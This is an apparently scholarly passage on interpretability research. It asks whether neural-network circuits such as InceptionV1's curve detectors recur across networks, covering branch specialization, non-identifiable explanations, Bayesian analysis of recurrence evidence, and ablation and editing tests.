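Guth and Ménard compared covariances, which describe a layer's neurons as a population, so their result doesn't show that any particular circuit recurs. For example, a layer with two neurons whose weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1) has the same covariance as a layer whose neurons have weights (√2, 0) and (0, √2). But in the first layer one neuron adds the two inputs and the other subtracts them, while in the second each neuron passes on only one input.

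*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that language models trained from different seeds had matching features only after a rotation, so their weights looked different until they were aligned. It proposes that features and circuits recur up to rotation. That seems more plausible for a transformer's residual stream than for InceptionV1's neurons, because InceptionV1 applies ReLU to each neuron separately.

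Comparing networks of different designs is harder, and Kaushik and colleagues knew of no method for comparing shared weight patterns across architectures. The spatial part of the weights is an exception. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) describes research on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design in which many filters act on one channel at a time. Millions of trained filters fell into a few classes resembling a Gaussian blur or its derivatives, and eight filters could replace them without a major loss of performance. Some of the eight are positive on one side and negative on the other, like the maps for high-low frequency detectors. These common building blocks make similar spatial layouts in different networks less surprising.

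### Features that settle in the same branch

Wiring may also recur on a larger scale, in the way a network groups its features. AlexNet's designers split its first two layers into two branches that exchange no information within those layers, so that each branch could run on its own graphics processor. During training, black-and-white Gabor filters formed in one branch and low-frequency colour detectors in the other. Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *Branch Specialization* that the same division appears when they retrain AlexNet, when they split the first layers of other architectures, and when they train those models on the Places dataset.

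"Branch Specialization" suggests that branches may only make visible a division that exists anyway. It tests this using the size of the weights between the first two layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. In versions trained on ImageNet and on Places365, neurons' connections differed most between colour and black-and-white. The next largest difference seemed to be frequency. This suggested that a network with more branches would also divide its features by frequency, and a small ImageNet model with four branches roughly did. It developed a high-frequency black-and-white branch, a mid-frequency branch that was mostly black-and-white, a mid-frequency colour branch and a low-frequency colour branch.

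Unlike the published evidence on curve circuits, these results both concern the weights and hold across two sets of training images. But they show only which broad groups of neurons connect, not the pattern of weights between any two features.

Curves also cluster in one branch. The 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons but all 30 of its curve-related ones, and Voss and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance below one in $10^{20}$. Another possible explanation is that this branch has the largest filters, which may suit curves. Against this explanation, they point to mixed3a, a neighbouring layer with fairly similar features, where the 5×5 branch has no curves but contains all nine of the layer's detectors for black-and-white versus colour. *What Matters in Branch Specialization?* trained small networks on Gabor patterns and found that even identical branches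 tend to specialize, so branches can specialize without differing in filter size. Voss and colleagues have the impression that branches for curves are common in other networks, but this is the only one they studied carefully.

Specialization may be self-reinforcing. The later part of a branch develops features that use what the earlier part provides, which in turn favours earlier features of the same kind. *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* derives a similar effect mathematically for networks without ReLU. In these networks, a feature tends to concentrate more in one of the parallel pathways as the pathways get deeper.

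A simplified case shows why. Suppose a feature can pass through either of two pathways, each a chain of $D$ equal weights. The strength $s$ of a pathway is the product of its weights. If training reduces the squared error, and $e$ is the remaining error in the combined strength, then

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=D\,e\,s^{\,2-2/D}.$$

Suppose the two pathways start at strengths of 0.01 and 0.02, with a combined target of 1. With one weight per pathway, both grow at the same speed and end at 0.495 and 0.505. With two weights per pathway, they keep their ratio and end at 0.33 and 0.67. With three, the stronger one grows disproportionately faster, and they end at 0.12 and 0.88. This explains why a feature might end up mostly in one branch, but not why curves should share a branch with spirals.

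In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) extended the search to the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. From mixed4b onwards, the 5×5 branches were associated mainly with animals, first in particular poses or positions and, in later layers, with particular species. Colour features relied heavily on a 1×1 branch in mixed4d. Bozoukov concludes that similar features tend to appear in branches with the same filter size throughout these layers. If so, filter size may matter more than Voss and colleagues suggested. The evidence is a selection of examples from one network, so it concerns recurrence between layers, not between networks.

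### A similar property built in a different way

ResNet18 may be an example of the opposite case, in which two networks share a property but produce it with different wiring. The Circuits articles trace the tolerance of InceptionV1's curve detectors for different radii to earlier neurons that respond to nested curves. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) describes a mechanism for tolerating changes of size that depends on residual connections, which InceptionV1 lacks.

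Each block in ResNet18 adds its input to its output, channel by channel. Longon looked for channels that respond to a small version of a pattern at the input and a large version at the output. Suppose a channel's input is 3 for the small version and 0.5 for the large one, while the block's output in that channel is 0.5 and 3. The sum is 3.5 for both sizes. The addition uses no learned weights, so the responses to the two versions must already be in the same channel.

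To meet Longon's criteria, a channel's final responses to its two preferred images had to be within a factor of 1.5 of each other, and enlarging the smaller pattern had to increase the block's output. About 18% of the channels in each of two intermediate blocks passed (23 in one and 46 in the other), including one that responds to a complex curve. Removing these channels reduced accuracy on enlarged photographs more than removing other channels did, relative to the effect at normal size. The difference was small but consistent.

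This doesn't yet prove that the wiring differs, because Longon tested the channels with synthetic images and did not trace the weights. Longon argues that if a block contains small and large versions of the same feature, there should also be small and large versions of the circuit that builds it. The comparison with InceptionV1 is also loose, because most of the 77 channels that passed may have nothing to do with curves.

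### A test of circuit recurrence

A proper test would start with the choice of networks, since each comparison isolates a different cause:

| Networks to compare with InceptionV1 | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Copies with different starting weights | Accidents of training |
| A copy trained on Places365 | Training images and categories |
| A copy trained on shuffled labels | Whether the categories matter at all |
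| An untrained copy | By-products of the architecture |
| AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 | Convolutional design |
| A vision transformer | Convolution itself |

The untrained copy matters because Mahner and colleagues found shared structure even among untrained networks, though it differs strongly from the structure trained networks share. The number of retrained copies matters too. If ten copies all had the circuit, up to 26% of all such copies could still lack it, at 95% confidence. With thirty copies, that limit falls to about 10%.

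Next, the researchers would write a rule for recognizing lines, early curves and full curves before looking at any weights. For curves, the rule could require a neuron to respond to drawings of curves in one orientation, and much less to straight lines and opposed curves. The rule should not depend on the neuron's input weights, or the search would select the wiring it is meant to test. The researchers should apply the same rule to sparse autoencoder features, because Gorton found curve features in InceptionV1 that no single neuron represents. Training two autoencoders per network would show how much the features depend on the autoencoder. The researchers should report every network in which the search fails.

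For each matched pair of features, researchers could then measure how a small change in the earlier feature, at each position, alters the later one. Averaging these measurements over many pictures would give a map much like a block of weights. Unlike multiplied-out weights, the map accounts for any ReLU in between, and the method also works for a transformer if the researchers keep the patches separate. They could rotate all the maps to a common orientation and correlate them with the map from InceptionV1, using randomly chosen earlier features from the same layer as a baseline.

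Two circuits can also look different only because they were found using different inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran an automated search for the circuit that language models use to copy sequences, with inputs of different frequency. The search found a different set of connections for each kind of input, yet connections found with one kind kept 81–97% of their effect on the others. A comparison of vision networks would therefore need to repeat the analysis on one network with different photographs, because a difference between two networks means little unless it is larger than the difference between those repeats.

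Finally, the researchers would have to change each network and predict the result. In the invented arch detector, for example, cutting the input from cup detectors should make the neuron respond to cups. Shuffling the positions of the five positive weights would test whether their spatial arrangement matters. On average, only one of the five would still lie on the arch, so the excitation from an arch would fall from 5 to 1. A detector that only counted early curves anywhere in its field would be unaffected. If the same changes had the same effects in retrained copies of InceptionV1, in AlexNet and in ResNetV2-50, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared circuit than similar pictures of their weights.

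## Whether recurrence favours one circuit explanation over its rivals

Recurrence can favour one explanation of a circuit over another only if the two predict different things in other networks. Suppose researchers retrained InceptionV1 thirty times and found curve detectors in every copy. They would know that curve detectors are not an accident of training, but they still might not know how neuron 379 works. It might add up short curves at particular positions along a longer curve, as the Circuits thread claims, or only count short curves of roughly the right orientation anywhere in its receptive field. Either mechanism could give every copy a neuron that responds to curves.

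### How one network can fit many explanations

Explanations of a network are non-identifiable if several incompatible ones pass every test applied to them. Méloux and colleagues took this idea from statistics and counted the surviving explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In their network for "exclusive or", 85 sub-networks gave the right answers on their own. They then tried to read each neuron in these sub-networks as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". Each sub-network had 535.8 consistent readings on average, for a total of about 45,500 candidate explanations. They also worked in reverse, starting from two algorithms and looking for neurons that might carry out the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing those neurons always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

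As the researchers widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. This resembles the argument that hard tasks leave few solutions, but the result concerns the number of explanations for a single network, not the number of solutions.

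A simple example shows how so many circuits can pass. Suppose twenty neurons each contribute 1 to a later neuron, and the network gives the same answer whenever the total is at least 10. Any ten of the twenty are then enough, which gives 184,756 circuits of ten neurons, and for each one the other ten neurons form a circuit that works equally well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) similarly proves that, in language models, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce a decision if it has some margin to spare.

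Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which the input is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Node A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does node B alone, so two circuits are equally small. Changing one node at a time rules out both. When the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, which a circuit containing only B can't predict. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves the circuit with both nodes.

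Repeating the same search also doesn't help to choose between rival circuits. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), researchers ran their circuit-finding procedure 40 times on 100 ImageNet classes, with different random seeds, and the circuits from any two runs overlapped by 97.3% on average. This shows that the procedure is stable, but a procedure could be perfectly stable because it always returned one circuit and never its rival.

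The problem also occurs outside toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. It is not always clear that such alternatives disagree. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared circuits that looked different but largely did the same job, whereas *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits from different but defensible choices of analysis were not interchangeable.

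None of these counts carries over directly to InceptionV1. In the Circuits work, a correct output was not enough. Each early feature also had to make sense by itself, and the weights between features had to form the expected pattern. But a curve neuron has thousands of small weights that nobody has explained, so rival explanations are still possible.

### When recurrence breaks a tie

A circuit explanation that fits one network by luck probably won't fit a second, so a second network can be used to test it. In AlexNet, the test would be to check whether the weights follow the tangent-curve pattern. Finding curve detectors there shows that the feature recurs, but it doesn't test the explanation of how the circuit works.

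Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be rival explanations and $R$ the observation that a feature recurs. Then

$$\frac{P(E_1\mid R)}{P(E_2\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid E_1)}{P(R\mid E_2)}\times\frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_2)},$$

where $P(R\mid E_1)$ is the probability of recurrence if $E_1$ is right. The probabilities in what follows are illustrative, because nobody has measured real ones.

If recurrence has a probability of 0.9 under both explanations, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so observing recurrence leaves even odds unchanged, however high the shared probability is. If the probability is 0.8 under one explanation and 0.2 under the other, recurrence shifts even odds to 4 to 1, raising confidence in the first from 50% to 80%. A failure to recur would instead lower it to 20%.

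The tangent-curve account and the account in which neuron 379 merely counts short curves are close to the first case. Both result in a curve detector, and neither explains why a network would learn one. The same applies to any rival accounts that differ only in how a network computes the feature.

### Why four networks are not four observations

Olah and colleagues showed examples of curve detectors in four networks. They had already found the feature in one of them, InceptionV1, so only the other three could test whether it recurs. Those three networks don't necessarily provide three independent pieces of evidence.

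If the results were independent under each explanation, one could multiply the factor of 4 by itself for each network and reach odds of 256 to 1. But classifiers that learn from the same photographs, by similar training and with the same kind of filters, tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a probability $c$ that a shared cause settles all four results at once, and that otherwise they are independent. If an explanation gives each network a probability $p$ of having the feature, the probability that all four have it is

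$$c\,p+(1-c)\,p^4.$$

The table compares an explanation with $p=0.8$ and one with $p=0.2$, starting from even odds.

| Observation | Odds | Confidence in the first explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One network has the feature | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Four independent networks have it | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Four networks, $c=0.1$ | 21 to 1 | 95% |
| Four networks, $c=0.5$ | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Four networks, $c=1$ | 4 to 1 | 80% |

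Even a one-in-ten chance of a shared cause removes most of the apparent strength of the evidence from recurrence. For the networks in the Circuits thread, this chance, $c$, is probably much higher. A network trained on different images, a vision transformer or a mouse provides stronger evidence than another ImageNet classifier because it shares fewer causes with InceptionV1.

Choosing which features to report after seeing the results also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose researchers look for ten unrelated features in a second network and report only one that they found. If each feature has a probability $p=0.8$ of recurring, at least one is almost certain to recur. With $p=0.2$, the chance is still $1-0.8^{10}\approx0.89$. The odds are then only 1.12 to 1, which raises confidence from 50% to 53% instead of 80%. Olah and colleagues reported that "a couple" of low-level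 features recur, but didn't list how many they had looked for. Researchers could avoid this problem by naming the features in advance or by reporting the results for all ten.

### The bottleneck in InceptionV1

Recurrence is more useful when a rival explanation depends on something peculiar to one network. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* notes, for example, that the 1×1 convolution before the detectors, which reduces 192 channels to 96, may partly explain why the fine-texture and coarse-texture factors came out so clearly in InceptionV1.

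This bottleneck can't force the weights into two factors, since it leaves room for up to 96, but it might sharpen the grouping. If it does, the factors should be blurred or absent in a network without a bottleneck. They should still be clear there if they reflect how high-low frequency detectors generally work. The Circuits thread reported similar factors in networks without a bottleneck. If we give this result a probability of 0.8 if the factors reflect how the detectors generally work, and 0.2 if the bottleneck sharpened them, it raises the probability of the first explanation from 50% to 80%.

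But the clear factors could also be an artefact of the factorization. The researchers extracted the two strongest factors in every network, so the method would have returned two factors whatever the weights were like. Suppose the result also has a probability of 0.8 under this explanation, and all three explanations start out equally likely. After the result, real factors and an artefact of the factorization each have a probability of 44%, and an artefact of the bottleneck has 11%, so recurrence counts against the bottleneck explanation but doesn't help us choose between the other two.

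One factor prefers fine texture and the other coarse, and their spatial maps are near mirror images. The factorization requires neither of these features, which is evidence against the result being an artefact of the method. A good control would be to run the same factorization on neurons in the same layer that detect something else. If this gave a similar pair of factors, the pair would be poor evidence for how high-low frequency detectors work.

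### Combing in networks trained on places

Some of the proposed explanations for combing, the slight response of curve detectors to perpendicular lines, lead to different predictions about other networks. If combing helps to detect fur, it should be especially useful on ImageNet, where a network has to distinguish over a hundred kinds of dog. If it reflects common objects such as wheels and clocks, networks trained on other collections of photographs should develop it too.

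Combing may instead be a by-product of the wiring. Line and curve detectors have to ignore repeated stripes, and InceptionV1's detectors seem to do so through weak inhibition from parallel lines beside the preferred one. In conv2d1, perpendicular lines already inhibit edge detectors. The Circuits authors suggest that responding to perpendicular lines may be an easy way to set up this inhibition and limit it without dedicated neurons in the previous layer.

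The combing in models trained on Places365 counts against explanations that depend on something special about ImageNet, such as its many dogs. It counts less against explanations based on wheels and clocks, which also appear in photographs of streets and stations. Suppose the probability of combing in a Places365 network is 0.3 if its purpose is to detect ImageNet's furry animals, 0.6 if it reflects common objects, and 0.9 if it comes from a convenient way to wire the network. If the three explanations were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities after finding the combing are 17%, 33% and 50%.

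The wiring explanation ranks first but is far from certain, and the ranking matters more than the figures. The Circuits researchers also saw combing in line detectors and in other shape features that derive from lines, which fits the wiring explanation more easily than one about the rims of clocks. They thought that editing the curve circuit could remove combing. If the edited network became worse mainly at recognizing furry animals, that would support the fur explanation for that network, regardless of where else combing occurs.

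### A choice that recurrence did not make

The Circuits thread proposes two ways a network might build a high-low frequency detector, either from texture neurons with no preferred orientation or from smaller detectors that already have a preferred orientation. Both produce the same feature, so finding it in AlexNet or ResNetV2-50 is about equally likely under either explanation.

The authors decided in favour of the unoriented neurons by reading InceptionV1's weights. If the observed weights had a probability of 0.9 under that construction and 0.05 under the other, reading them would move even odds to 18 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. Finding the feature in any number of further networks would not change the odds.

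The factors that the authors later found in three other networks are a different kind of evidence, because they concern weights. They make it more plausible that the same construction is common, but they add little evidence about InceptionV1, whose own weights had already favoured that explanation.

### The same features, rival explanations

Research on small networks that combine shuffles shows that extensive recurrence can still leave the explanation unsettled. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two of these shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second. These shuffles form the group $S_5$, and the same task exists for any finite group. Researchers can check such a network on every possible input.

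Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks work with matrices. In their account, the network turns each input $a$ and $b$ into a matrix, $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies the two, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is highest for the correct answer. Adding hours on a clock is the simplest case. The matrices are then rotations, and the score is $2\cos\big(2\pi(a+b-c)/12\big)$. For 7 + 8, the answer 3 scores 2 and the answer 4 only 1.73.

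Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two designs on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and the features behind this account recurred every time. Each network relied on a few irreducible representations, which are ways to write a group's elements as matrices that can't be split into smaller ones. Fifty networks trained on $S_5$ differed in which representations they used and how many. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks share a family of circuits, but that which members of the family a network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

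Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from the trivial case of single numbers. In their account, most neurons test simple facts about the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves the card in position 1 to position 5.

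The first shuffle moves the card from position 1 to some position $k$, and the second fills position 5 with the card from some position $m$. The combined shuffle moves the card from 1 to 5 only if $k=m$. If positions 1 to 5 have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the neuron can test this by adding the value of $m$ and subtracting the value of $k$, because the result is zero exactly when $k=m$. For $m=2$ and $k=4$, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4, so the neuron fires, which rules out every shuffle that moves the card from 1 to 5. ReLU sets negative results to zero, so the network needs further neurons with the signs reversed to detect them.

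Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their account equally well, so they looked for evidence that would distinguish the two. Their account predicts that a neuron's values are nearly constant over each set of shuffles that share a relevant fact (a coset), and this held for the great majority of neurons in 128 networks trained on $S_5$. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which removes the problem with negative sums. The networks' average loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$, and the matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

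In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found both earlier features in all the networks they examined, but argued that neither account explains how the neurons work together. They proposed a third account that combines the two, in which the matrices only rearrange a small set of points.

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses an explanation as a shortcut to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. With their explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and took about a third of the time needed to check every input. With the coset explanation, it could not guarantee a minimum accuracy for any of them, though Wu and colleagues caution that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation. Many of the networks for which their own proof failed departed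 from their explanation in identifiable ways. Both features recurred in every network, but the best available explanation held for only about half of them.

Some of the recurrence may come from training itself. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a similar network that squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU. They proved that training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation for almost any random starting weights. For groups in which order doesn't matter, such as hours on a clock under addition, the neuron settles on the representation that is strongest at the start. Any account of the finished network has to fit this pattern, so the pattern gives little reason to prefer one account over another.

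Rival explanations may also be the same explanation at a more abstract level. For modular addition, the kind done on a clock, researchers had described one circuit that adds angles and another that averages two points on a circle, and had found both in one network. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both circuits narrow down the answer much as remainders identify a number. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. At this level the mechanism recurs, though the weights differ. Building curves from lines may recur in a similarly abstract sense, even if the tangent-curve weights don't.

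### Mechanisms found in only one network

The absence of recurrence can also be weak evidence against an explanation. Some of the 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on $S_5$ learned representations that most of the others did not, but those representations were still real in the networks that had them. Similarly, Wu and colleagues proved their accuracy guarantees separately for each network, so a guarantee for one still holds if the explanation fails for another.

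How much a failure to recur matters depends on how strongly the explanation predicted recurrence. Suppose a correct account of InceptionV1's wiring would have a probability of only 0.3 of also fitting AlexNet, because the designs differ, while a mistaken account would appear to fit with a probability of 0.1. If the account doesn't fit AlexNet, confidence in it falls from 50% to

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7+0.9}\approx44\%.$$

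If InceptionV1's curve circuit did not recur in AlexNet, that would weaken the claim that any good classifier must detect curves this way much more than it would weaken a claim about InceptionV1 alone. Olah and colleagues made both kinds of claim, one about InceptionV1's circuits and one about universality.

### Edits, ablations and replacements

Experiments on the network itself test its wiring more directly, but each kind misses some things. An ablation removes a component and shows whether the network needs it. In the example with nodes A and B, removing A changes nothing because B still carries the signal, although A was active and connected to the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes theoretical work suggesting that training can spread a task over several components in this way. Removing one of the ten curve neurons might therefore have little effect, even if the network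 normally uses it.

Ablations can also support more than one account. Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the neurons' activity that corresponds to the main matrix for the product, and the loss rose from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Stander and colleagues removed every neuron that didn't fit the coset pattern, and 126 of their 128 networks lost no accuracy. Both results are sound, and each group took its results as support for its own account.

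Edits are more informative if the explanation predicts a specific effect. Olah and colleagues regarded this as the way to falsify a claim about a circuit, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to say what changing a weight will do. Stander and colleagues predicted that reversing the signs of the values from both inputs would do no harm, while reversing those from only one would ruin the network. Accuracy was 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. But when Wu and colleagues made the same interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, the effects were in the same direction. A successful prediction is therefore strong evidence for an explanation only if its rivals predict something else.

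For curve detectors, this is a reason to shuffle the weights from early curves rather than cut them. Cutting them should weaken neuron 379 under almost any account, including one in which it only counts short curves.

Hand-built replacements show that a mechanism is sufficient. The handwritten curve network responds to simple drawings much as InceptionV1 does, so the tangent-curve algorithm can produce those responses, but another algorithm might too. Chughtai and colleagues ran a stricter test by replacing neurons inside a trained network with the exact entries of the product matrix, which reduced the loss by 70%. This shows that the next layer can use those entries, but not how the original neurons produced their values, the point that Stander and colleagues later disputed.

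The equivalent test for InceptionV1 would be to replace the original ten curve detectors with the handwritten ones and measure how well the whole network still classifies photographs. The handwritten detectors would probably do worse, since they don't handle colour and texture well. The size of the drop in accuracy would indicate how much of the real circuit the simple account leaves out.
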